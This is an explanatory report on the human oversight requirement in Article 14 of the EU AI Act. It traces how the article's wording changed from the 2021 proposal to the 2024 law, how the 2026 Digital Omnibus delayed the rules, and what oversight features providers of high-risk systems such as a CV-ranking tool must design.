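# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

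## The AI Act's high-risk rules and where Article 14 fits

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The rules are stricter for riskier uses of AI, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It allows high-risk systems only if they meet a detailed set of requirements. It sets transparency duties for chatbots and some other systems. Most AI falls into a minimal-risk group, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

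Human oversight, set out in Article 14, is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. People must be able to understand such a system while it runs, monitor it, overrule it and stop it.

### Which systems are high-risk

The high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Much ordinary software does not do this and falls outside the Act. Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, one based on product safety and the other on a list of sensitive uses.

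The product route applies to AI systems covered by the laws in Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws on such things as medical devices, toys and lifts. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of these laws, and that law also requires a third party to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous.

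The other route, Article 6(2), relies on Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area, the annex gives an exhaustive list of uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating a person's creditworthiness, so a system is not high-risk merely because it operates in one of these areas. The Commission can change the list only by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that Parliament and the Council gave it in the AI Act.

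On both routes, classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if the company presents it as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the company's examples and product positioning promote them.

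Some systems with an Annex III use can still escape the high-risk class through what the Commission calls the filter, in Article 6(3). A system passes the filter if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
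- it performs a task that only prepares an assessment.

The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates their personal characteristics. A company that relies on the filter must document its reasoning and register the system.

According to the Annex III part of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system is still high-risk if a person takes the final decision. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human in the process does not change, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk whether it rejects people by itself or hands the ranking to a recruiter. In the Commission's view, human oversight comes in after classification, because Article 14 requires every high-risk system to allow for it.

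Human involvement matters here only as a way to help show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system only improves finished human work. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) takes an example from the guidelines on employment. A system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already fixed may pass the filter as a narrow procedural task. A system that works out the required qualifications from a general description of the job does not pass on that ground. Requiring the recruiter to approve the finished text would not by itself exempt it, since the Commission rules out exemption by "simply" adding a requirement for human involvement.

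The European Commission published these draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026. Data Protection Report gave 23 June as the closing date for comments, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a page on its AI Act Service Desk, later gave 23 July. That page still describes the guidelines as awaiting formal adoption, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by the autumn of 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft does not settle how to comply with Article 14. The Commission must issue separate guidelines on the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the Omnibus extended that task to the duties of users in Article 26.

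### Providers, deployers and the route to market

Two parties have most of the duties. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its authority, other than for personal purposes. A software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that buys the tool to fill vacancies is a deployer. The employee the chain assigns to watch over the tool is the overseer.

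Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes a provider when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report mentions the case of an organisation that builds an agent for sifting CVs. A deployer that becomes a provider has to design the oversight features itself and can no longer rely on a supplier for them.

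The provider must ensure that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management (Article 9), data quality (10), technical documentation (11), automatic logging (12), information for deployers, including the instructions for use (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). The approach comes from product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a toy or a lift meets certain requirements before selling it. Article 14 is therefore mainly a rule about how to build a system. The rules on how an organisation should staff and run oversight are mostly in Article 26.

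Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider goes through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. The provider then declares conformity and affixes the CE mark, also used on toys and electrical goods. Annex III systems also go into a register. Afterwards, market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, can check what the provider has done.

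Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system. The Act currently foresees assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, only for biometric systems. For products under Annex I, the AI requirements become part of the assessment required by the sector's own law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it follows the relevant standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements, including human oversight.

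Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming its system meets the legal requirement the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing the standards for the AI Act. Without them, a provider has to work out for itself what a general requirement such as effective oversight means for its product.

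### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission labels every amended passage in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, published as *Article 14*, and the article has no such label. Its paragraphs are set out below.

Under the basic duty in Article 14(1), providers must design and develop high-risk systems, with suitable human-machine interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

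Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that can arise from using a high-risk system for its intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters in particular where these risks remain even though the system meets the other requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider may use either or both of two types of measures. Under point (a), the provider builds measures into the system before it goes on the market, where this is technically feasible. Under point (b), the provider identifies measures that are suitable for the deployer to carry out.

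Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand properly what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor its operation so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, especially where the system informs or recommends decisions that people then take;
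- (c) to interpret the output correctly, with the help of the tools and methods available;
- (d) to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Overseers must be "enabled" to do the things in this list, so the provider has to give them that ability, but Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

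Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, the use of biometric data to identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The oversight measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

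### When the rules apply

Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

The European Parliament and Council explained the delay in the recitals, the numbered statements before the articles of an EU law, which guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. According to recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus, the technical standards were late, and so were the common specifications and guidance that might have stood in for them. Member states had also been slow to set up national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. Holding providers to the original date would therefore have raised their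 costs by more than the legislators thought justified. The new dates are fixed and, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, do not depend on when the standards are published, so a company cannot count on a further extension if the standards are late again. The Omnibus also softened the general duty to train staff in AI.

For some products, Article 14 may apply only in part, or not directly at all. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular requirements for Annex I systems where the sector's own law gives equal or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. The overall level of protection must not fall. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include human oversight but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. It does not cover Annex III systems, such as those for hiring, credit or policing. The Commission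 must adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027, and either Parliament or the Council can block one by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period. Until then, a maker of medical devices, for example, cannot be sure whether it will have to meet Article 14 in full.

Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, a category that includes industrial robots. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, while for those in Section B, which includes aviation, lawmakers are to add matching requirements to the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the "relevant" requirements from the section of the AI Act that contains Article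 14, and from four other articles on quality management, logs, post-sale monitoring and incident reporting. Makers of AI-enabled machines will therefore probably face some version of the oversight requirement. However, Article 26 is not among the listed articles, so the Omnibus does not guarantee an equivalent of the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The article leaves unclear whether this exemption covers only the individual copies already sold. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends it to later units of the same type and model, provided that at least one unit was lawfully placed on the market before that date and the design stays the same. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore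 remain on sale for years without meeting Article 14. If the provider significantly changed the design, it would lose the exemption and have to go through the conformity assessment.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the systems' design changes. Article 111(1) sets a separate deadline for the EU's own large-scale databases for borders and policing, such as the Schengen Information System. AI components of these databases that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 must be brought into compliance by 31 December 2030.

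## How the wording changed from the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. To become law, it needed the agreement of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, and of the directly elected European Parliament. Each settled its own version before the three institutions negotiated a common text. Article 14 therefore exists in four versions, one from each institution and the final negotiated text.

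The wording began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), or COM(2021) 206. Ministers adopted the Council's version, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022. Its text is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note dated 25 November. Parliament voted for its amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote. EUR-Lex, the EU's online legal database, shows the amendments next to the Commission's wording. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the institutions adopted the Regulation in 2024.

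Much of Article 14 hardly changed between the proposal and the law. The basic duty in Article 14(1), including the word "effectively", is the same in both, as is the overseer's ability to disregard, override or reverse an output. Most of the changes concern how far the duties go and who has to carry them out.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
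| Understanding the system, Article 14(4)(a) | "fully understand" | "understand" | "be aware of and sufficiently understand" | "properly understand" |
| Limit on the list of abilities, Article 14(4) | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | Same as the Council | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Factors that determine the measures, Article 14(3) | None | None | Specific risks, level of automation, context | Risks, level of autonomy, context of use |
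| Stop procedure, Article 14(4)(e) | "Stop" button or similar procedure | Same as the Commission | Must reach a safe state; exception where stopping adds risk or harms performance | Must reach a safe state; no exception |
| Two-person verification, Article 14(5) | Two people verify and confirm | They do so separately; exception for policing, migration, borders and asylum | They need competence, training and authority; no exception | Separate verification by competent people; the Council's exception |
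| Who may act as overseer | Recital only | Competence, training and authority (Article 29) | AI literacy, support and authority (Article 14); qualifications, training and resources (Article 29) | Competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |

### From "fully" to "properly"

In the Commission's version, overseers had to be able to "fully understand" what the system could and could not do. Taken literally, this standard was impossible to meet for many machine-learning systems, since even their developers cannot explain every output.

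France, which chaired the Council's work in the first half of 2022, removed the word "fully" that January. It gave its reasons in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note of 13 January with the same title as the later general approach. The changes to Article 14(4) were meant to clarify that the technical requirements fall on the provider, and to keep them from being "too excessive, depending on the circumstances". In the same note, the French Presidency also softened the Commission's requirement that training data be free of errors. It added "to the best extent possible", because data sets can never be completely free of errors.

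Parliament also rejected "fully", replacing it with "sufficiently", and limited the duty to the "relevant" capacities and limitations of the system. The adopted text keeps "relevant" and requires overseers to be able to "properly" understand those capacities and limitations. "Properly" appears in none of the three earlier versions of this point. The negotiators evidently wanted less than complete understanding, but they chose to qualify the verb rather than adopt the Council's unqualified "understand". The drafts do not show how much knowledge "properly" demands.

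The same point of the article contains a smaller compromise on monitoring. The Commission wanted overseers to monitor the system so that they could detect signs of anomalies and deal with them "as soon as possible". The general approach required only that overseers be able to monitor the system and did not mention anomalies. Parliament kept the Commission's wording. The adopted version mentions anomalies but omits "as soon as possible". Article 14 therefore has no express standard of speed that an overseer who notices a fault late, or an authority that wants to criticise the system's design for the delay, could cite.

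The 2024 law follows the Council's wording on interpreting the system's output almost exactly. The Commission's proposal had required overseers to be able to interpret the output in light of, in particular, the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools. The Council deleted the characteristics and made the tools an example. Parliament did not amend this point.

### How proportionality entered the article

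The Commission's proposal already contained the words "as appropriate to the circumstances". The French Presidency added "and proportionate" in January 2022, in the same set of changes that removed "fully". Its stated aim of avoiding excessive requirements therefore applies to both changes. Parliament later adopted the Council's opening sentence of Article 14(4) almost word for word, including "and proportionate", so the two institutions agreed on this point by the time negotiations began.

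The subject of that opening sentence also changed. In the proposal, the oversight measures, including those the user would carry out, had to enable overseers to do the things on the list. Since the Council's redraft, the provider has had to supply the system "in such a way that" overseers are enabled to do them. This fits the Presidency's aim of placing the technical duty on the provider. It also ties the list more to the product as delivered and less to what the combined measures achieve once the system is running.

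The other proportionality clause came from Parliament. Its version of Article 14(3) required human oversight to "take into account" the specific risks, the level of automation and the context of the AI system. The negotiators tightened this by requiring measures to be "commensurate with" these factors, and they replaced "automation" with "autonomy". Automation usually means how much of a task a machine performs, while autonomy means how far it can act without human involvement. A program that sorts thousands of forms by a fixed procedure can be highly automated but have little autonomy. The change probably aligned the clause with the Act's definition of an AI system, which refers to levels of autonomy.

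After adding this list to paragraph 3, the negotiators cut "to the circumstances" from paragraph 4, perhaps because they thought the phrase redundant. Paragraph 4 therefore has no standard of its own for what is "appropriate and proportionate", and a reader has to look for one in paragraph 3 or in the purpose of oversight in paragraph 2. A provider of a low-autonomy tool may rely on the clauses in paragraphs 3 and 4 to justify simpler measures, but a provider of a highly autonomous system has to expect stricter ones.

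Parliament also wanted proportionality in the basic duty. Its version of Article 14(1) would have had people oversee high-risk systems effectively "as proportionate to the risks associated with those systems". The negotiators did not adopt this phrase. The law therefore applies proportionality to the oversight measures and the list of abilities, but Article 14(1) does not apply it to the duty to make effective oversight possible.

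### Parliament's proposals on AI literacy and stopping

Parliament tried to write requirements for overseers into Article 14 itself. It wanted them to have sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge needed to use AI systems in an informed way, as well as "the necessary support and authority". It also wanted oversight to allow a thorough investigation after an incident.

None of this is in the final Article 14, but some of it appears elsewhere in the Act. AI literacy became a general duty of providers and deployers under Article 4, which the Digital Omnibus on AI has since softened. Recital 91 of the adopted Act still treats an adequate level of AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence. Support and authority became part of the deployer's duties in Article 26. This fits the Act's division of duties, since a provider cannot control whom its customers employ.

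The Commission's proposal for Article 14(1) required high-risk AI systems to be designed so that they "can be" effectively overseen by people. Parliament's amendment omitted "can", requiring that the systems "be effectively overseen". Read strictly, this would have required effective oversight to take place, whereas the Commission's text required only that the design make it possible. The omission may have been a slip, since the sentence is awkward in other ways and Parliament did not explain it. The adopted Act uses "can be".

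Parliament added a condition and an exception to the Commission's proposed requirement for a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Commission had not specified what should happen once the procedure was used. Parliament required it to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which matters for a machine that could do harm if it froze halfway through a movement. Under the exception, humans did not need to be able to intervene or stop the system where their interference would increase the risks, or would "negatively impact the performance" in view of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

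The first ground of this exception is easy to justify, because switching off a system that is keeping a patient or a process stable may be more dangerous than leaving it on. The second ground, reduced performance, was much wider. Nearly any interruption reduces the performance of a system that normally works well, so a provider could have argued that its product needed no stop procedure at all. The negotiators kept the reference to a safe state and dropped the whole exception. They did not publish a reason, so it is unclear whether they rejected the idea or thought the words "safe state" and "proportionate" already covered the dangerous cases.

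### From "user" to "deployer"

The 2021 proposal placed few duties on the organisations that would use high-risk systems. Under its Article 29, the forerunner of today's Article 26, they had to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system according to them, suspend it if they saw a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control. No article required them to put a qualified person in charge of oversight. Only recital 48 mentioned the "competence, training and authority" of overseers, and users could decide how to organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider had indicated.

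Several comments from member states on human oversight concerned the user, and the French Presidency announced in January 2022 that it would deal with them in a new Article 29. In its general approach, the Council turned the recital's phrase into a binding duty for users to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 29(1a)). Article 29(4) also required users to "implement human oversight" on the basis of the instructions for use.

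Parliament replaced "user" with "deployer" in this article because the old term could be confusing. A "user" could also be a clerk operating the system or a member of the public dealing with a chatbot. Parliament's amended Articles 13 and 14 still refer to users in places, but the adopted Act uses "deployer" throughout.

Parliament's text would have placed heavier duties on deployers than the Council's. To the extent that they controlled the system, deployers would have had to ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the resources needed "to ensure the effective supervision of the AI system". Before using a high-risk system at work, they would have had to consult workers' representatives with the aim of reaching an agreement. For most Annex III uses, they would also have had to assess the effect on fundamental rights, describe their arrangements for human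 oversight, and not use the system if they could not produce a detailed plan to reduce the harm.

The negotiators built Article 26(2) on the Council's sentence and added "the necessary support", which echoes Parliament's Article 14. They left out the phrase about ensuring effective supervision. Elsewhere they kept weaker forms of Parliament's additions. Employers must inform workers and their representatives but need not seek an agreement with them, and fewer deployers have to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Article 26(3) keeps the deployer's discretion over its own resources, now called a "freedom". The deployer's oversight duties grew between 2021 and 2024, mostly through requirements on who must be appointed, but the adopted wording does not expressly make the deployer answerable for how well that person performs.

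### Biometric identification and the demands from outside

The 2021 proposal already required two people to check a biometric identification. The French Presidency added that they must verify it "separately", which the Council of the EU said was to ensure that the provision is effective. Without that word, two officers could have checked the same match together, or one could have signed off on the other's decision. Parliament added that both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2024 law includes both additions.

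The Council also added the exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which was in its text by the end of 2022. Parliament's version had no such exception, but the negotiators accepted the Council's.

The Council of the EU explained its concessions to the police only in general terms, writing that several changes took account of the "particular specificities" of law enforcement authorities and were meant to give them appropriate flexibility, subject to safeguards. It gave no separate reason for relaxing the two-person rule. It also spared the police from disclosing sensitive operational data when they report risks to providers, and exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from the duty of public bodies to register as users. Recital 73 of the adopted Act adds little to the explanation, as it also refers to the specificities of these areas.

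Data protection authorities had pressed in the opposite direction. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 18 June 2021. They called for a general ban on using AI to recognise faces and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, which would have left far fewer cases for the two-person rule to cover. They also asked for highly qualified human oversight, so that people would keep their right under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

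Some governments saw the same connection. In written comments that the Council of the EU (2021) collected that autumn, Belgium pointed to the importance of Article 22 of the GDPR and suggested testing the proposal with companies and other operators before settling its wording. Parliament came closest to writing the link into Article 14. Its version of Article 14(2) singled out cases in which decisions based solely on automated processing produce legal or otherwise significant effects, language close to that of Article 22. The negotiators did not adopt this wording, and Article 14 does not mention the GDPR.

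Civil society organisations focused on the users of AI systems and the people affected. In November 2021, European Digital Rights (a network of digital rights groups) and more than a hundred other organisations called for a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also wanted users to assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying a high-risk system. Parliament's version of the Act included this requirement, and the adopted Act contains a narrower one.

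Industry associations objected to requirements that no product could meet literally, such as error-free training data. The same concern with cost and feasibility appears in the Council's and Parliament's texts. The Council described its changes to the high-risk requirements as making them more technically feasible and "less burdensome for stakeholders", and Parliament wanted a recital saying that the requirements would not add undue burdens or costs. Removing "fully" and adding "proportionate" fit this concern well. However, the Council did not attribute these changes to particular member states or lobby groups, so neither word can be traced to a specific demand on this evidence.

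### The origin of the automation bias clause

The duty to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, according to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They find that the legislative history gives minimal insight into why the Commission included it. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law that explicitly names a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names, although overseers are prone to others. Psychologists had documented it in aviation and other fields long before the current generation of AI.

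The surrounding documents do little to explain where the clause came from. In its proposal, the Commission recalled the Council's October 2020 call for more effort against bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that this discussion stayed generic. Two recitals of the draft also mentioned bias, but did not discuss people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier found a fuller account in an opinion of Parliament, which warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, referred to experiments, and called for safety by design and for oversight based on appropriate training. They quote the passage without a date and do not claim that the Commission drew on it, so it does not establish the clause's origin. Recital 73 of the adopted Act, which covers human oversight, has no comparable explanation.

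The Council shortened the clause on over-reliance by removing its reference to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, where over-reliance is most obviously a problem. Parliament left the clause in Article 14 unchanged, and the adopted version keeps the reference, as the Commission had proposed.

Parliament proposed a separate duty in Article 16 for providers to ensure that overseers "are specifically made aware of the risk of automation or confirmation bias". Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes. Unlike Article 14, this duty would have required providers to make sure the warning reached the overseers. The negotiators left it out without public explanation, perhaps because providers often have no direct contact with their customers' staff. The law therefore mentions only automation bias and asks for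 awareness of it, and the record contains no discussion of whether awareness is enough to counter it.

### What the drafting history can prove

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the objectives of the law, and may also consider its drafting history. In *Wightman* (2018), the Court held that a member state can withdraw its notice to leave the EU, and it drew support from the history of the withdrawal clause. The drafters had rejected amendments that would have made leaving harder, and they explained why in their comments on the draft.

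Legislators may drop a proposal because they disagree with it, think the text already covers it, or give it up in exchange for something else. The institutions negotiated the final text of the AI Act behind closed doors and did not publish reasons for each choice, so the rejected amendments to Article 14 are hard to interpret. The lack of an exception to the stop procedure in the final text is some evidence that providers cannot escape the requirement merely because stopping harms performance. It is weak evidence that a provider must build a stop function that would itself put people in danger.

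The removal of "fully" supports the firmer conclusion that a court would have little ground to require complete understanding of a system. All three later versions left the word out, and the Council gave a reason at the time.

An explanation by one institution carries limited weight in interpreting a law. In *Antonissen* (1991), a case about how long jobseekers may stay in another member state, the Court refused to rely on a declaration in the Council's minutes because the provision's wording did not refer to the declaration's content. By the same reasoning, the French Presidency's remark about excessive requirements matters only as far as the word "proportionate" expresses it. The remark came from the chair of one institution at an early stage, and Parliament may have adopted the same word for a different reason. Recitals carry more weight because both legislators adopted them.

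A comparison of English drafts is limited because the Act is equally authentic in all official EU languages. The fine distinction between "properly" and "sufficiently" may be weaker or absent in another language, and the Court would have to reconcile the versions in light of the law's purpose.

The drafting history is least helpful in interpreting the word "effectively". The Commission included it in the 2021 proposal, and the other institutions kept it without discussing how to measure effectiveness. Supporters of a less demanding reading can point to the restored "can be", the change in the opening sentence of paragraph 4 and the loss of Parliament's phrase about effective supervision. Those who read the article more strictly can reply that the legislators added proportionality everywhere except to the basic duty, and kept the aim of preventing or minimising risks.

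## What providers must build so that people can understand and monitor the system

Article 14 does not list the screens, warnings or reports that a high-risk system must include. The provider works out what is needed from the risks of its product and explains these features to its customers and the authorities. For example, a software firm might sell a supermarket chain a tool that reads CVs and application forms for shop and warehouse jobs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and ranks them. A recruiter at the chain would oversee the tool and decide whom to invite to an interview.

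### The risks that oversight has to address

The provider's work starts with risk management, which the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* describes as a continuous process that lasts for the system's whole life. The provider identifies and estimates the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adds others that emerge from data on the system in use, and adopts measures to deal with them.

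This process covers misuse as well as proper use. Article 3 of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024, an unofficial copy). *Recital 65*, on the European Commission's site, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". The firm has to consider that a recruiter with 600 applications and twelve interview slots will predictably read only the top of the list, and that a store manager may try the tool on supervisor posts, for which the firm never tested it.

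Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The firm cannot hire more recruiters for the chain, but it can state how long a proper review of an application takes.

Article 9(5) also sets an order for the measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It also gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. Suppose the firm finds that its tool gives low scores to people who have been out of work for several years, many of them parents. If it can correct the model, it has to do so. A warning beside the affected applications and a passage in the instructions can address only the risk that remains, which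 must be acceptable.

Article 9 does not mention human oversight by name, but Article 14(2) gives oversight particular importance where risks persist despite the other requirements. A recruiter's vigilance therefore cannot excuse a fault that the firm could have removed. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, offers no legal interpretation but supports this on practical grounds. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to the paper, the system's providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

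Before the sale, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has defined in advance. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Read literally, this means the provider must test the oversight features as well as the ranking model, for example by asking trial recruiters to find errors in a list. The Act does not specify how many errors they should find.

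### Built into the tool or left to the deployer

The provider then divides the oversight measures between its product and its customer. A warning beside a CV that the tool could not read is a built-in measure under Article 14(3)(a). A rule that a recruiter must read every such CV in full falls under point (b), because the firm can write the rule but only the chain can carry it out. Both measures are needed, since a busy recruiter may ignore the warning if no rule requires a full reading, and recruiters need the warning to know which CVs the rule covers.

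A provider would find it hard to defend relying on instructions alone, even though Article 14(3) allows "either one or both" types of oversight measure in the European Commission's consolidated text. Article 14(1) calls for suitable interface tools, and Article 9(5) puts reducing risk through design ahead of providing information. For example, a firm that could easily build a warning into its system would struggle to justify only telling recruiters in a manual to look out for errors.

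*Recital 73*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, describes measures that should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. For instance, the ranking tool might be unable to send rejection letters, so that no applicant can be turned down until a recruiter acts. Systems should also include mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene.

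Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to Article 14 with more concrete advice. The guide grew out of a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop AI systems under an authority's supervision. It is not legally binding, and AESIA offers it as practical help until harmonised standards exist. The current revision dates from 10 December 2025, and AESIA planned to update it after the Omnibus. The guide uses two invented systems as examples: one that proposes welfare payments and an insulin pump that proposes doses.

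AESIA asks the provider for an interface that both technical and non-technical staff can use, and for a governance model. The governance model covers who supervises the system, what procedures they follow and what training they receive, including a check afterwards that they have understood it. The provider drafts the governance model for the period when the system is in use, and the deployer adapts it to its own organisation.

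For high-risk uses, AESIA's guide usually recommends that a person validate each of the system's actions before it takes effect ("human in the loop"). It advises against leaving people to correct actions afterwards ("human on the loop"). This goes beyond Article 14, which does not require prior approval of every output. In recruitment, the guide leaves open what the recruiter would have to validate. If recruiters validate every score, including the lowest, the tool saves little time, but if they validate only the shortlist, nobody checks the people the tool ranked low.

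AESIA's non-binding guide also makes the deployer responsible for identifying which of the Act's requirements the system must support, and for confirming through acceptance tests that it does. This suits a system that one customer commissions, but not a product sold to hundreds of employers. Under the Act, the provider must ensure that the system meets the requirements, whatever its customers ask for, and the guide cannot shift that duty.

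### Knowing the limits and noticing failures

Article 14(4)(a) covers both understanding a system's limits and noticing when it fails. Knowing the limits is most useful to the recruiter when making a decision. If the firm tested the tool only for shop and warehouse jobs, a message saying so on the screen where the recruiter creates a vacancy might stop them from opening one for an accountant, whereas a statement on page 40 of a manual will not. AESIA recommends adapting the language to each group of users, so the recruiter would see a plain sentence and the chain's technical staff would see the test data behind it.

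Interface design affects how carefully people review an output. The EDPS warns that even the colours used to display a decision can lead an operator to accept it hastily. For example, a bright green "92" beside a name looks like an approval. The EDPS also advises against showing too much information or over-simplifying the language. Neither Article 14 nor the EDPS provides a measure of the right balance, so a provider has to find it by testing its screens with real users.

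The Act does not define anomalies, dysfunctions or unexpected performance. In the ranking tool, an anomaly might be a well-qualified applicant in last place. A dysfunction might be a file reader that drops the second page of every CV. Unexpected performance might be a gradual fall in scores after the chain rewrites its job advertisements. The recruiter might spot the anomaly by reading applications, but the other two problems show up mainly as patterns across hundreds of cases, which someone who opens one file at a time will miss.

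The tool therefore needs an overview as well as a page for each applicant. In AESIA's welfare example, the officials in charge see how accurate the system's predictions have been, how consistently it treats similar families, and the details of every prediction and decision. A similar screen for the chain could compare this month's scores with earlier ones and show how applicants with similar experience fared. Staff also need to know what performance to expect so that they can recognise when it is unexpected, which is why the provider has to declare a level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

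Alerts draw attention to individual cases. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, gives dashboard warnings as one way to do this. According to the EDPS, a system will not necessarily hand difficult cases to a person. It may register high uncertainty and still carry on unless its designers have built in an explicit mechanism for deferring to a human. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an operator when, for example, a person's income records conflict with the income they declared.

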